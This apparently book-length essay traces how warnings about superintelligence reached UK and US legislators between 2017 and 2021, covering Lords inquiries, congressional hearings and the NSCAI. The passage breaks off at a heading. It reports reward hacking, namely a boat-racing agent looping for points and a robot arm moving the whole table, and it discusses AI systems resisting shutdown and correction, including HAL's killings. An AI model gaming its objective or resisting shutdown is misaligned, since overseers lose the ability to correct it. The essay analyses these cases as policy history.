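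The warning is hard to explain by self-interest alone. Slowing everyone down might have helped OpenAI catch up with DeepMind, but broad rules on AI would also have covered Tesla's self-driving software.

In March 2023 Musk signed an FLI letter asking laboratories to pause work on the most powerful models for six months, and that July he announced his own AI company, xAI. It is now part of SpaceX, and in 2026 Musk is competing in the race he wanted regulators to slow down. Tesla is also developing humanoid robots. Brooks remains unimpressed, and in February 2026 called Musk's vision of robot assistants "pure fantasy thinking", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *An MIT roboticist who cofounded bankrupt robot vacuum maker iRobot*.

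## The House of Lords inquiry into AI, 2017–2018

On 29 June 2017, the House of Lords appointed a select committee to examine the economic, ethical and social effects of AI. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, chaired the 13-member committee. It received 223 written submissions and questioned 57 witnesses, compared with 67 submissions and 12 witnesses for the Commons inquiry of 2016. Bostrom testified on its first panel, on 10 October. This was probably the best chance anyone had in these years to explain the argument about superintelligence to a British select committee, but the word "superintelligence" does not appear in the transcript.

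### Bostrom, Hall and Wooldridge

Bostrom appeared with two computer scientists, Wendy Hall of Southampton and Michael Wooldridge of Oxford. Hall was co-leading a government-commissioned review of the AI industry, which came out five days later. The committee's *Collated Oral Evidence Volume* shows that Clement-Jones opened by asking for the biggest opportunities and risks "over the coming decade". That period excluded most of Bostrom's subject, since he had told another Lords committee in 2014 that machines had a fair chance of surpassing people by mid-century.

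Bostrom answered the question as Clement-Jones had put it. He said that AI research might shed light on how the brain works, that companies such as Google and Facebook would use AI to improve searches and advertisements, and that self-driving cars might start to affect society. He also mentioned autonomous weapons and surveillance, giving China's use of facial recognition as an example of the latter. Hall said that most of his examples were "pretty negative" and turned to health care. Asked about AI's limits, Bostrom said that existing systems had very little ability to reason, use common sense or truly understand language, and that nobody knew how far this would change in ten years.

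Viscount Ridley, a science writer, raised general AI by asking about the claim in Wooldridge's written evidence that there had been essentially no progress towards it. Wooldridge called general AI "the dream of conscious machines" that are self-aware and can hold a conversation like the one in the room. He said, "possibly provocatively", that there had been no substantial progress on it. All the real advances of the past decade, he said, were in narrow tasks such as recognising faces, where a program can learn from huge numbers of examples. He thought general AI was not impossible but was "not in sight at the moment".

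Wooldridge's answer was clear but addressed a slightly different question, since neither AGI nor Bostrom's argument requires a machine to be conscious. He seems to have seen the difficulty, because when Lord Giddens called his claim "rather central", he replied that "we need to be clear about what I meant by that". Nobody asked him whether he thought general AI without consciousness was also out of sight.

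Giddens, who had asked Bostrom to summarise his book in 2014, now raised the Chinese room, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. Someone who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a rulebook for matching Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols. People outside receive sensible replies to their questions, but the person inside understands neither. Searle concluded that a computer, which also just follows rules for handling symbols, doesn't understand anything either. Giddens added that to master meaning, something has to act in the real world and have a "saturated knowledge of human society", and he could not see how AI would ever manage it.

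Bostrom replied that older AI programs did have this problem. They might use the letter A to stand for an apple and draw logical conclusions about it, but they could not recognise an apple. Newer systems learn what an apple is from thousands of pictures, and an artificial agent can also learn by handling apples in a virtual world, or real ones if it has a robot body. Its symbol is therefore connected to something. That was a good reply to Giddens's point about the real world, but Searle would say that the machine still understands nothing. Bostrom could have given a stronger reply, that the danger doesn't depend on understanding in Searle's sense. If the room gives better military advice than any general, that advice can help one side defeat another even if nobody inside the room knows what it means.

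The other questions took Bostrom further from his own field:

- On whether Britain was doing enough, he described Canada's national AI strategy, worth 125 million Canadian dollars, and a further 170 million for the new Vector Institute from governments and industry. A senior academic could earn half a million dollars a year at a big technology company, so universities needed something better than "business as usual". Britain risked losing its lead unless it too made AI a national priority.
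- On jobs, he doubted that AI would be the main cause of unemployment within ten years. Offshoring and Amazon's effect on shops might matter more, so he preferred a general policy for the labour market to one aimed at AI.
- On NHS data, he thought a one-off set of records for training an algorithm might not be worth much for long, since China had just put one to two million health records online for free. Continuing access to British patients' records was different. Any company that wanted to advise those patients would need it, which gave the NHS something to bargain with.

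These were sensible answers, but the committee went on to hear from the National Data Guardian, NHS Digital and several specialists on employment. It had no other witness so closely associated with superintelligence. The answer about Canada is also hard to square with the doubts about faster progress in computing that Bostrom had shared with peers in 2014. In 2017 he told them how other countries were speeding up AI, and did not repeat the reservation. (A later section considers why his wording changed between audiences.)

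Bostrom came closest to his usual subject when the Bishop of Oxford asked about ethics and regulation. He agreed with Wooldridge, who opposed a general AI law. He then said that many AI researchers wanted to act responsibly but were unsure what this meant, and mentioned the "more radical visions" of where AI might lead in the long run. He thought people could perhaps already commit to making the "transition to the machine intelligence era" benefit all of humanity rather than just one company or nation. He had recommended this "Common Good Principle" at the UN two years before.

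A peer who had read *Superintelligence* would have understood what Bostrom meant by the principle, but anyone else could have taken it as a remark about sharing profits. The principle concerns who should benefit from a very powerful system, and it assumes that somebody can direct that system. Bostrom did not mention that directing it might be difficult.

Ridley then read out a passage from FHI's written evidence and asked if Britain could gain an advantage by settling the ethics early, as it had with the Warnock report on embryo research. "Not exactly," Bostrom said, because he did not think anyone could work out all the ethics of AI and put them in place. Britain could, however, "occupy the moral high ground", which would help it recruit researchers who wanted to work for responsible employers. This was a shrewd argument for a committee interested in competitiveness, but it made safety and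 ethics sound like a way to attract talent and gave the peers no reason to think that neglecting them could be disastrous.

Wooldridge gave the most alarming evidence of the afternoon. He described a "flying landmine", a £20 drone carrying explosive, a camera and a tiny computer, which would fly around London until it recognised a human being, without needing to know who it was, and then blow up. He said a smart master's student could already build the software, and he wanted Britain to work with other countries on the problem. The following month, FLI released *Slaughterbots*, its film about a very similar weapon.

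Neither Ridley nor Giddens asked Bostrom whether advanced AI could be dangerous, though both knew his views, and he did not bring it up. Nobody in the room was hostile to him, and Ridley had gone to Mexico the year before to debate with him, which he declared as an interest. With about two minutes left, Clement-Jones took the last two questions together and asked each witness for the most important thing to do. Bostrom recommended following Canada's example, better access to government data, and leadership "in the moral space with a long-term vision".

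### What FHI and CSER put in writing

The committee's *Artificial Intelligence Call for Evidence* (2017) set a deadline of 6 September and asked for no more than six pages. FHI and CSER both sent submissions that were more direct than Bostrom was in person.

In the passage that Ridley chose to read out, FHI proposed that the government start by committing itself to AI research "for the common good", which would show Britain's leadership in governing AI. This matches what Bostrom told the peers, but FHI's evidence also covered the risks Bostrom had left out. The Entrepreneurs Network's *Artificial Intelligence?* (2018), a British think tank's comment on the committee's report, describes the evidence as "explicit about long-term AI safety concerns" and mentions FHI's offer to help with policy.

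CSER's submission came from Simon Beard, with help from colleagues including Shahar Avin and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. According to the summary in Beard (2017), in *Written Evidence to Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, it had three parts:

1. Who gains from AI. Beard told the committee to care about how the benefits are distributed as well as how large they are.
2. Catastrophic risk from future advances in AI. Beard offered this in reply to the committee's question about ethical implications, the same corner into which such evidence had to fit in 2016.
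3. Governance. Beard covered how governments might reduce the risks, and also how their intervention could make matters worse.

The last point is unusual in a submission to legislators, who generally hear from people who want them to act. It also addresses a worry Ducey had raised with Musk that summer about regulating a technology before anyone understands it. CSER's order probably suited this audience better than Bostrom's approach. Peers who cared about inequality would find that concern on the first page and catastrophe on a later one, whereas peers who listened only to Bostrom heard about a wide range of topics but not catastrophe.

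The committee did not call anyone from CSER to give oral evidence, but on 16 November some members visited Cambridge and met academics at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. The Centre is CSER's sister organisation and had sent its own submission.

### "Far more mundane"

The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence published its report, *AI in the UK*, on 16 April 2018. In the summary, the committee wrote that many hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality". It said it had discussed superintelligent machines and a world without work, but believed that AI's real opportunities and risks were "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature".

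The committee relied on rather little evidence for this. Its first chapter defined artificial general intelligence, explained that "artificial intelligence" in the report would normally mean the narrow kind, and stated that there had been "little to no progress" on the general kind. The footnote cites only Wooldridge's written submission. By the committee's definition, a general AI has to think or "at least simulate convincingly" all of a person's intellectual abilities, but Wooldridge had told the committee that he was talking about conscious machines. The committee therefore applied his claim about progress towards consciousness to a kind of AI that may not require it, and omitted his qualifier "possibly provocatively".

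In the second chapter, on public opinion, the committee reported that many witnesses blamed Hollywood and the press for frightening people, and for drawing attention to "threats which are still remote", such as superintelligence, at the expense of more immediate ones. Its sources for the point about remoteness were John Naughton, an academic and newspaper columnist, and Toby Walsh, the Sydney professor who had called Musk alarmist. Walsh could support this with his own survey of researchers, with its forecast of 50 years or more. The committee did not cite FHI, CSER or any survey of AI researchers in either passage.

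The Entrepreneurs Network complained that the peers were "missing the existential risk in the room" and pointed to a different survey from 2017. Researchers in that survey gave, on average, an even chance that AI would outperform people at every task within 45 years. This differs little from Walsh's result. Both surveys put human-level AI around the 2060s, which one could reasonably call remote. But the committee, which wrote of "little to no progress", might have told its readers that many people in the field expected general AI within the lifetime of today's children.

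A bigger problem with the reasoning is that the peers took evidence that superintelligence was a long way off as grounds to conclude that it was not among AI's real risks. A danger that is 50 years away and might take decades to prepare for could still deserve a paragraph on who should be preparing. In 2016 the White House had at least argued for setting the long term aside, on the grounds that the right policies for the next few years were almost the same either way. The Lords committee gave no such argument, and may not have noticed that it needed one.

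The committee did use work from FHI and CSER on another subject, the misuse of AI. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, published in February 2018 by 26 experts from those two centres, OpenAI and elsewhere, was about criminals and hostile states using AI over the next few years. The committee cited it in the first pages of its report, in a footnote about fraudulent emails that imitate the way a person writes. As at the UN, officials found misuse much easier to take up than loss of control.

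Most of the committee's recommendations were about data, skills, investment, the NHS and the law. It thought that AI-specific regulation was "not appropriate at this stage", preferring existing regulators and a shared ethical code based on five principles. It wanted research funders to require applicants to show they had considered how others could misuse their work. It also proposed a global summit to agree norms for AI. Britain hosted a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 on the dangers of the most advanced models.

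The peers had good reason to be wary of hype. Their history of the field describes two "AI winters", when enthusiasm collapsed after researchers had promised too much. They inferred from this that the excitement at the time was "unlikely to be sustained indefinitely". No comparable collapse has followed so far.

The government published its response that June, and AI Standards Hub's *Official policy proposals and consultations* lists it among the official documents on AI. FHI and CSER had submitted their warning through the most formal channel open to them, but none of the committee's main recommendations concerned superintelligence. Ministers were obliged to answer the committee, but they did not need to take a position on that subject.

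### The meeting on long-term risk, July 2018

On Thursday 19 July 2018, three months after the report, Bostrom made his full case in Parliament at an evening meeting that was not an evidence session. The all-party parliamentary groups (APPGs) for future generations and on AI held it jointly, and Martin Rees chaired it. The APPG for Future Generations dates the meeting to 2017 on its website, but 19 July was a Wednesday that year, and the Intergenerational Foundation's *New APPG launched to fight for Future Generations* (2018) shows that the group started in January 2018.

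The organisers were not neutral. Cambridge students had set up the future generations group with researchers from CSER, Rees's centre, and Clement-Jones co-chaired the other group. However, two of the four speakers were sceptics, and they spoke first.

Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, had been a deputy chief technology officer in Obama's White House and helped run its 2016 consultation. According to CSER, he told the meeting that AI would most likely remain a collection of narrow systems, with people coordinating them. He expected steady progress, which society would feel as a series of small shocks rather than an intelligence explosion. He said policymakers should therefore worry less about machines seizing control than about people losing control by building systems too complicated and interconnected for anyone to understand or secure. He also thought people would use AI to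 attack and oppress each other through autonomous weapons, cyberwarfare and surveillance.

Felten's account of losing control resembles the one Anthony Aguirre of FLI gave the White House in 2016, when he warned that organisations would come to depend on systems they no longer understood. So Felten, a leading sceptic, and Aguirre, a leading worrier, agreed that things could go wrong this way without an intelligence explosion, but they differed on whether the system might also have goals of its own.

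Joanna Bryson, who worked on AI at the University of Bath, objected to the idea of superintelligence. She had already told the parliamentary group on AI in September 2017 that worries about a "singularity", a runaway growth in machine intelligence, were "misplaced", according to her summary, *250 words of advice on AI policy to the UK* (Bryson, 2017). She argued that intelligence is a form of computation, which takes time, space and energy. The number of possible plans grows very quickly with their length. With 100 possible actions there are 10,000 two-step plans, and there are more possible 35-move games of chess than atoms in the universe. No machine can search through everything, so "omniscience is not a real threat", and no single algorithm will solve all of AI.

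The arithmetic rules out omniscience but not superintelligence, which only has to be much better than people, and people face the same explosion of possibilities with far less computing power. Chess programs have beaten every human player for years while examining only a tiny fraction of the possible games.

Bryson told the meeting that AI already exceeded natural intelligence "in every regard", and described language as the first AI and writing as an early step towards superintelligence. She thought people had been living with increasing intelligence for thousands of years and that the new digital kind continued the trend. She was more concerned about inequality, since AI makes individual workers easier to replace, and about keeping people and companies legally responsible for what their systems do.

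Bostrom spoke third. He said there was a very real chance of a superior general AI within a few decades, because the recent excitement was about methods that learn from raw data and so apply to a much wider range of problems. He gave the politicians three challenges. One was keeping such systems under human control. If people could not do this, he thought it "virtually certain" that the systems would sooner or later harm humanity. Another was preventing a race between countries that already had nuclear weapons. The third was that people might mistreat AI systems, if these came to deserve moral consideration as laboratory mice do.

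His evidence to the select committee nine months earlier had not mentioned the control problem. Here, after the committee had finished its work, he put the problem first and said that far too little money and effort was going into it, given that the risk might be existential.

Bryson had no chance to reply on the night, so she published two corrections to Bostrom's talk alongside her own.

The first was about speed. Bostrom had used DeepMind's Go programs as an example of extremely fast growth, and as evidence that AI could get past the limits Bryson had described. Bryson wrote that graphs by Felten and by Miles Brundage, who had reviewed Bostrom's book in 2015, showed that computer Go had improved in a straight line. She argued that anyone following the line could have predicted, to within a few months, when a program would beat the best humans, and that people were surprised only because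 they ignored the steady progress until a machine passed them. She added that people design games like Go to be fun for humans, so the same methods might not work on problems that nobody designed.

This is a good objection, and it also counts against Musk, who had told the governors that experts thought the Go victory was 20 years away. If progress is predictable, governments can anticipate problems. But Bryson's explanation of the surprise is less comforting, because it means that even specialists can overlook a linear trend until it crosses the human level, and the trend does not stop at that level.

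She thought the most important point was one of Felten's, that "we aren't going to build apes". The argument was that nobody would put every human ability into a single system and then give it the drives of a primate. The first part has not held up well, because a single general-purpose model can now write, translate, program and do mathematics. The part about drives does not address Bostrom's fourth premise, as Yann LeCun's remark about testosterone had not, because a machine that counts sand would not need an ape's drives to resist being switched off.

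Bryson also corrected Bostrom on the history of AI safety. He had said that people had taken it seriously for only about five years, in a few groups at places such as Oxford and Berkeley. Bryson wrote that this was false and "drives me insane". Engineers had worked on safe software for decades, her own doctorate of 2001 was on the systems engineering of human-like AI, and she had a paper at a 2002 symposium on safe learning agents. She was right about the history, and Bostrom's audience might well have thought that a handful of philosophers had invented the subject. Her correction leaves open whether the older methods are enough for a system that has a reason to resist correction.

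Shahar Avin of CSER, the last speaker, was the most useful to a legislator. He went through four things that governments might try to control:

- Algorithms, where he thought regulation was very unlikely to work because ideas spread.
- Computer hardware, which is far easier to regulate because a few countries have most of it. But governments knew very little about what people were using it for, and would need to find out first.
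- Data, which governments were already regulating, though not very well.
- Talent, meaning how a country educates, employs and keeps track of the people who build AI.

Hardware turned out to be the input that most deserved attention. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, largely for the reason Avin gave, and researchers now write about "compute governance" as its own field. The Lords committee had said a good deal about data and talent, but Bostrom had told it nothing about chips as clear as Avin's argument.

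### The debate of November 2018

The House of Lords debated the committee's report on 19 November 2018. Rees spoke in the debate. Because he had chaired the July meeting, he was better placed than anyone else in the chamber to say that the committee had left something out.

In *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report) Debate*, Rees called the report "timely and balanced". Most of his speech was about opaque decisions, privacy, fake videos, the power of internet companies and job losses. He summarised *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which is also about the near term. He spoke at length, and rather movingly, about disabled and elderly people who cannot cope with services that have moved online. He asked the minister whether the earnings of robots could pay for Scandinavian levels of welfare, with enough human carers for everyone who needs them.

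He discussed advanced AI only near the end. Computers learn from millions of examples, he said, but to learn about human behaviour a machine would have to watch real people in real homes, which would be unbearably slow for it. If that barrier were surmounted, "and perhaps it never will be", machines' much faster thoughts could "give them advantages over us". He then contrasted DeepMind's growing confidence with Rodney Brooks's doubts, and concluded that it was crucial to be aware of AI's potential. He did not say what the advantages might lead to, or ask the minister to do anything about them.

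Rees made a similar assumption to Giddens, that a machine has to live among people to understand them. Training language models on the enormous amount that people have written removed much of that need. This was not obvious in 2018, and the assumption was reasonable at the time.

The Bishop of Oxford, Steven Croft, told the House that when he joined the committee, the prospect of conscious machines, killer robots and artificial general intelligence had kept him awake at night. He now thought these were "a generation away and probably more", and other worries had replaced them. But killer robots were not that far off. Wooldridge had said at the committee's first session, minutes after the bishop asked a question about ethics, that a student could already build one.

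The government's position has since moved. In a written answer of 17 December 2025, a minister accepted that there was considerable uncertainty about superintelligence but said that the possibility "must be taken seriously" (Lloyd, 2025). The Lords held a debate on superintelligent AI on 29 January 2026, in which one speaker quoted a warning from the government's AI Security Institute about a "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control over advanced AI systems" (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

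## The US Congress and federal commissions, 2018–2022

On 26 June 2018, Greg Brockman of OpenAI told a formal hearing of two subcommittees of the US House Science Committee that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive sooner than most people expected. In their briefing note, committee staff wrote that the hearing's purpose was to understand the difference between narrow and general AI and to examine research towards general AI (House Science Committee, *Artificial Intelligence With Great Power Comes Great Responsibility*, 2018).

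### Brockman's case for taking AGI seriously

Brockman left loss of control out of his 2016 statement to Ted Cruz's subcommittee. His later statement, *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, opens with OpenAI's definition of AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". His examples were starting companies, making business deals and writing books. The definition concerns what a system can do, so it avoids the earlier confusion over consciousness in the Lords inquiry.

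He described narrow and general AI as two ends of a spectrum. Engineers trying to solve harder problems had ended up building more general systems, because letting the machine learn worked better than supplying it with rules. Nearly all the recent progress came from one idea, the artificial neural network, in a form that dated from the 1980s. The difference was that computers could now run larger networks, though even in 2018 the usual network had only about as many artificial neurons as an insect has real ones.

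Brockman then described the three things AI systems are built on: algorithms, data and computing power. He said data was becoming less of a constraint because newer systems could learn from simulations or unlabelled text. In his oral testimony he mentioned a network that had "learned by reading 7,000 books". No member asked about this network, the first GPT, which OpenAI had released two weeks earlier and whose successors power ChatGPT.

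His argument centred on computing power. OpenAI had found that the amount used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.5 months, a 300,000-fold increase in six years. Under Moore's law, a rule of thumb for computer hardware, a doubling every 18 months would have produced only a 12-fold increase. (Both figures actually fit a period of about five years and four months.) He told the members to imagine a phone battery whose life grew from one day to 800 years and then, five years later, to 100 million years. He expected the growth to continue for at least another five years, a forecast checked in a later section.

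Brockman wrote that nobody knew whether this would be enough to produce AGI, and that it was "unwise to be too confident in either direction". That was the right conclusion from his evidence, because he could list achievements in image recognition, translation and games but had no way of calculating how much more computing power a system would need to start a company. But to prepare, a government only needs a reason to think that AGI within a decade or two is a serious possibility, and Brockman gave a better one than Musk had given the governors.

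### "The core danger"

Brockman wrote that the core danger of AGI was its "potential to cause rapid change". He warned that people might end up in a world they did not want before they noticed where they were heading, and that this world would probably differ more from the present than the present does from the 1500s. In his oral statement he said that machines might pursue goals their operators had specified badly, malicious people might take over systems already in use, or the economy might grow out of control for its own sake instead of improving people's lives.

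This worry is broader and vaguer than Bostrom's. Members could accept it without having any view about what goals machines might have, which probably helped. But most members thought of job losses when they heard "rapid change".

Brockman came closest to Bostrom's argument in a list of open questions. He asked how to avoid systems that do harm "in blind pursuit of a poorly-specified goal", and called this the technological version of what happened to Bear Stearns, a Wall Street investment bank that collapsed in March 2008 after betting heavily on mortgages. It was a good example for legislators because everyone in the room remembered the financial crisis, and it didn't require them to imagine robots. It also illustrates Bostrom's third premise fairly well, since a bank full of clever people can do great damage while pursuing a goal that leaves out most of what matters.

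The comparison does not hold for the fourth premise. When Bear Stearns failed, the Federal Reserve helped a rival buy it within days. A very capable AI system with a bad goal would have a reason to prevent that kind of rescue. Brockman did not mention this or extinction.

He was clearer about races, warning that a military arms race towards AGI would put pressure on countries to deploy a system before they had properly checked that it was safe. People disagreed about whether making AGI act on its operators' values would be easy or unimaginably difficult, and nobody knew, so he said any project had to leave enough time for it. OpenAI had just published a charter promising to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI first. The promise was unusual for a laboratory, although OpenAI would judge whether a rival qualified.

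Brockman asked governments to measure progress in AI, so that they could replace intuition with forecasts, and to lay the foundations for international coordination. He thought measurement was also the most practical way to begin coordinating, because each government's measurement team would want to compare methods with its counterparts abroad. Both requests were sensible and inexpensive, but he did not say what a government should do if the measurements were alarming. The White House's 2016 plan for monitoring had the same gap.

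### What the members asked

Barbara Comstock, the Virginia Republican who chaired the hearing, said in her opening statement that AGI was "decades away". She quoted Musk on the risk to civilisation and asked whether people might one day lose control of their own machines. She called this "farfetched", though she acknowledged that scientists were discussing it, and said her constituents were more concerned about cybersecurity, privacy and jobs.

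Tim Persons, the chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, testified that general AI was unlikely "for decades if at all". Daniel Lipinski, an Illinois Democrat, then asked why Brockman disagreed. According to the official transcript, Brockman said that he did not know the GAO's report well enough to comment on it, but that the growth in computing power had left everyone "in a fog" for the next five years. Persons replied that many people in the field were "mildly skeptical", because the problems were extremely complex and nobody had even properly defined human intelligence.

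Persons's reply didn't address the trend in computing power, and a system can outperform people at their jobs without anyone having defined intelligence. Lipinski was short of time and moved on to employment. After the hearing, Comstock sent Persons a question about AGI, and Persons wrote that the GAO's assessment "did not explicitly focus on narrow AI versus AGI". The members had heard what sounded like an official forecast set against a company's, but the official one was based on much less work than they might have supposed.

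Marc Veasey, a Texas Democrat, asked the panel how much people should worry about "doomsday" scenarios. Brockman compared thinking about AGI in 2018 to thinking about the internet in the late 1950s. He said the internet's designers had neglected security, people had spent 30 years trying to fix the results, and the same thing might happen with AGI in much less time. He said that malicious users, unsafe technology and bad decisions about who owned it were all real risks. Persons warned against letting science fiction drive the discussion. Veasey then asked about malicious actors, the one danger on Brockman's list that did not depend on AGI.

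Randy Weber, the Texas Republican who chaired the other subcommittee, asked the three witnesses to answer yes or no: would losing dominance in AI put the United States in a really bad position to compete? All three said yes. Brockman had written in his testimony that a good outcome was less likely the more adversarial the climate in which people built AGI. His yes does not strictly contradict that, because a country can lead without racing recklessly, but Weber had given him no room to explain this and he did not try.

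Brockman had changed his position on openness. In 2016 he had told Cruz's subcommittee that the biggest risk was losing the openness of AI research. Now, when Debbie Lesko, an Arizona Republican, asked about espionage, he said the field needed to discuss which things were "too powerful and should be kept private". Eight months later OpenAI withheld the full version of its next language model, GPT-2, for fear of misuse.

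Brockman also told Jerry McNerney, a California Democrat, that Congress did not need to create a new agency. He thought existing agencies could do the measuring, and was encouraged by talk of giving the job to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Musk had told the governors the year before that creating a new regulator was the first step.

Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist, understood the argument about computing power best. He had used neural networks in the 1990s and had recently worked through part of a tutorial on Google's AI software. He said that the algorithms had not changed much but the difference in computing power was "breathtaking", and that there would be a huge leap forward even without another brilliant idea. The GAO's experts had met a year earlier, which was already a long time in AI, so he wanted to revive the Office of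 Technology Assessment, an advisory body that Congress had stopped funding in the 1990s. He had also stayed up late reading *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which the Lords committee had cited that April.

### Li and Carbonell

In her opening statement, Fei-Fei Li, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory and also worked for Google, argued for "human-centered AI", which would draw on sciences such as psychology, help workers instead of replacing them, and take account of its effects on society. She did not mention AGI. She later said her own doomsday scenario was to wake up in 20 years and find the field's leaders no more diverse than they were then. In a written answer to Comstock, she cautioned against making AGI the focus, because researchers disagreed on whether the distinction between AI and AGI made sense and because AI was already affecting finance, criminal justice and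 health care.

Li was right about the present, and current harms are a good reason to spend time on existing systems, but those harms aren't evidence about whether more capable systems would be harder to control. She quoted the philosopher Shannon Vallor's remark that "machine values are human values", but the worry about alignment is that people may fail to give machines the values they intend.

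Jaime Carbonell of Carnegie Mellon, who had worked on AI for over 40 years, missed the hearing because of a medical emergency. His written statement contains the most careful account of how AGI might come about. He called AGI an "aspirational goal" and expected researchers to approach it by making narrow methods steadily broader. One step was transfer learning. A person who can drive a car soon learns to drive a small truck, but software trained for a car would misjudge the truck's height, braking and turning circle. Another step was to build networks that could redesign themselves for each new task. He noted that pundits had repeatedly been wrong to declare achievements impossible for AI, but said it would take time and much research to find out whether AGI was achievable.

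Carbonell later told Comstock that this gradual path would leave "ample time to weigh the ethical implications". He and Brockman both thought that AGI would grow out of existing methods, but Carbonell expected the growth to be slow enough for people to examine each step, while Brockman feared that it would not be. Because Carbonell was absent, no member could question them together about this.

### The boat that went in circles

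The clearest explanation of misalignment came after the hearing, in reply to one of four written questions that Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, sent the witnesses. He asked about AI "psychopaths" such as Norman, a system that MIT researchers had deliberately trained on frightening images, and whether flawed humans could create a "perfect consciousness". He also asked whether anyone would create an algorithm that overrides its data.

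Brockman answered the last question with an experiment. OpenAI had trained a system to play a boat-racing video game and rewarded it for its score, assuming that it would score highly by finishing the race quickly. The system instead found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit the same targets each time they reappeared, while catching fire and crashing into other boats. Brockman explained that the system had found an unexpected way to do exactly what its designers had asked, rather than ignoring its data. They had really wanted a high score within "the spirit of the game", which was much harder to write down.

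The example of the boat in a video game is better evidence than Musk's hypothetical share portfolio because it describes a real event, and it is easier to follow than the Bear Stearns comparison. But the boat cannot stop anyone from switching it off, so the example supports the third premise but not the fourth. It also appeared in an appendix, which few people other than Dunn's staff were likely to read.

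Carbonell, whose research was partly on networks that respect fixed rules, answered the same question by saying that Asimov "got it right" with his laws of robotics. The boat example shows why rules may not be enough, since someone still has to write rules that match what they intend.

### Jack Clark in 2018 and 2019

Jack Clark, who handled strategy and communications for OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, had testified to a different House subcommittee ten weeks before Brockman. In *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (2018), he asked for shared ethical norms, more funding for AI students and retraining, and better measurement of AI. He covered safety in a paragraph on systems that make mistakes "alien" to their developers. AGI appeared only in OpenAI's charter, which he attached at the end.

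Nobody took it up at the hearing on 18 April. The subcommittee's chairman, Will Hurd, a Texas Republican who joined OpenAI's board in 2021, did ask Terah Lyons about the next technical milestone. Lyons had helped to run the White House consultation in 2016 and now led the Partnership on AI, a body founded by the big technology companies. She said that researchers were looking towards more general systems and that these were "probably decades" away, according to the hearing transcript, the House Oversight Committee's *Game Changers* (2018). Hurd did not ask Clark, the only witness whose employer was trying to build such a system.

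Another witness, Ben Buchanan of Harvard, said that AI safety made people think of *Terminator* but that the real problem was subtler and the risk "still quite severe", and no one asked him to explain. Darrell Issa, a California Republican, later played a recording of HAL 9000, the computer in the film *2001*, being switched off. He sensibly concluded that people should be able to question an algorithm and get an honest answer. But HAL also killed most of the crew to avoid being disconnected, which is almost exactly the fourth premise.

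Clark spoke most strongly about export controls. When Issa asked whether the government needed power to restrict exports of AI, as it did with satellites and nuclear technology, Clark called this "a question of existential importance to, basically, the world". He argued that such controls would not work, because AI ran on consumer hardware and used mathematics that 17-year-olds learn everywhere. Many AI programs did run on consumer hardware, but the largest training runs did not. Brockman told the Science subcommittees in June that OpenAI's latest game-playing system had needed about 10,000 machines, more than universities could easily get. This fits what Shahar Avin told British politicians in July about regulating hardware.

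Clark also defined an objective function for Hurd, the goal that a system is built to pursue, and warned that a system given the wrong goal will "mindlessly work towards that". When Hurd asked how to judge a contest to improve a programme such as Medicare, Clark suggested measuring how long each person took to get through the system. He could not think of anything too bad that would result, though he advised checking first. A system given that goal might reject applications because that is the quickest way to process them.

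Hurd and Robin Kelly, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, published their conclusions that September in *Rise of the Machines*, which covered jobs, privacy, bias and malicious use.

Clark testified again on 26 June 2019, exactly a year after Brockman, this time to the full Science Committee. The hearing was on AI's "societal and ethical implications", and members focused on existing systems. *Chairwoman Johnson's Opening Statement for AI Ethics Hearing* (Johnson, 2019) mentioned "hostile terminators" only as something from films, and the Republican Jim Baird talked about narrow AI. The other witnesses included Joy Buolamwini, known for her research on racial and gender bias in face recognition, and the discussion covered bias, work and health care, according to COSSA's *House Science Committee Hosts Hearing on Societal and Ethical Implications*.

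Clark (2019), in *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, did not use the term AGI, although he described OpenAI as trying to build "general-purpose AI systems". He still used much of Brockman's evidence. He repeated the 300,000-fold figure and added that weaknesses in AI systems could grow with the computing power behind them. He told the story of the boat, and of a simulated robot arm that was supposed to slide a hockey puck across a table but moved the whole table instead. He thought such failures might matter a great deal in the long term, but that careless design and testing were doing more harm at the time. He wanted the government to fund something like a weather service for AI, to track its progress and warn of problems ahead.

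Clark went further in a list of research for universities to do, which included tools for detecting bias or "incorrigible behaviors" in AI systems. In technical usage, a "corrigible" system lets people correct it, so the phrase referred to Bostrom's fourth premise, but Clark did not explain it and few legislators would have recognised the reference.

He explained in a footnote that he could speak bluntly because OpenAI did not sell products and so had no business that regulation might harm. OpenAI had created its for-profit arm three months earlier, and Microsoft announced a $1 billion investment in it the following month.

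### The National Security Commission on AI

In August 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence through that year's defence act. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired the 15-member commission. Its members included Eric Horvitz, Andrew Moore and Steve Chien, who had all testified at Cruz's hearing in 2016. Brockman was the only witness from that hearing who did not join.

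One member of the commission, Jason Matheny, knew the argument about superintelligence well. He had worked at FHI and written about human extinction before he ran the intelligence agencies' research office. It is hard to tell how much he or anyone else pressed the subject, because the commission did much of its early work in private. A privacy group sued, and in June 2020 a federal judge ruled that the commission had to open its meetings and publish its records.

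AGI was a marginal topic in the final report of March 2021, which runs to more than 700 pages. The commissioners started from the claim that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era", and their main concern was China. They wanted the government to raise its spending on non-military AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026. On safety, they mostly asked whether soldiers and officials could have justified confidence in the systems they used, and recommended more testing, more research on robustness and a bigger role for NIST. They opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons but wanted the United States to declare that only humans would authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China.

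Several of these measures would also help with advanced AI. But the commissioners treated the race as something to win, whereas Brockman had told Congress that a race was one of the main dangers. The part of their report closest to his second request recommended talks with Russia and China about how AI might affect a military crisis.

### The comments to NIST

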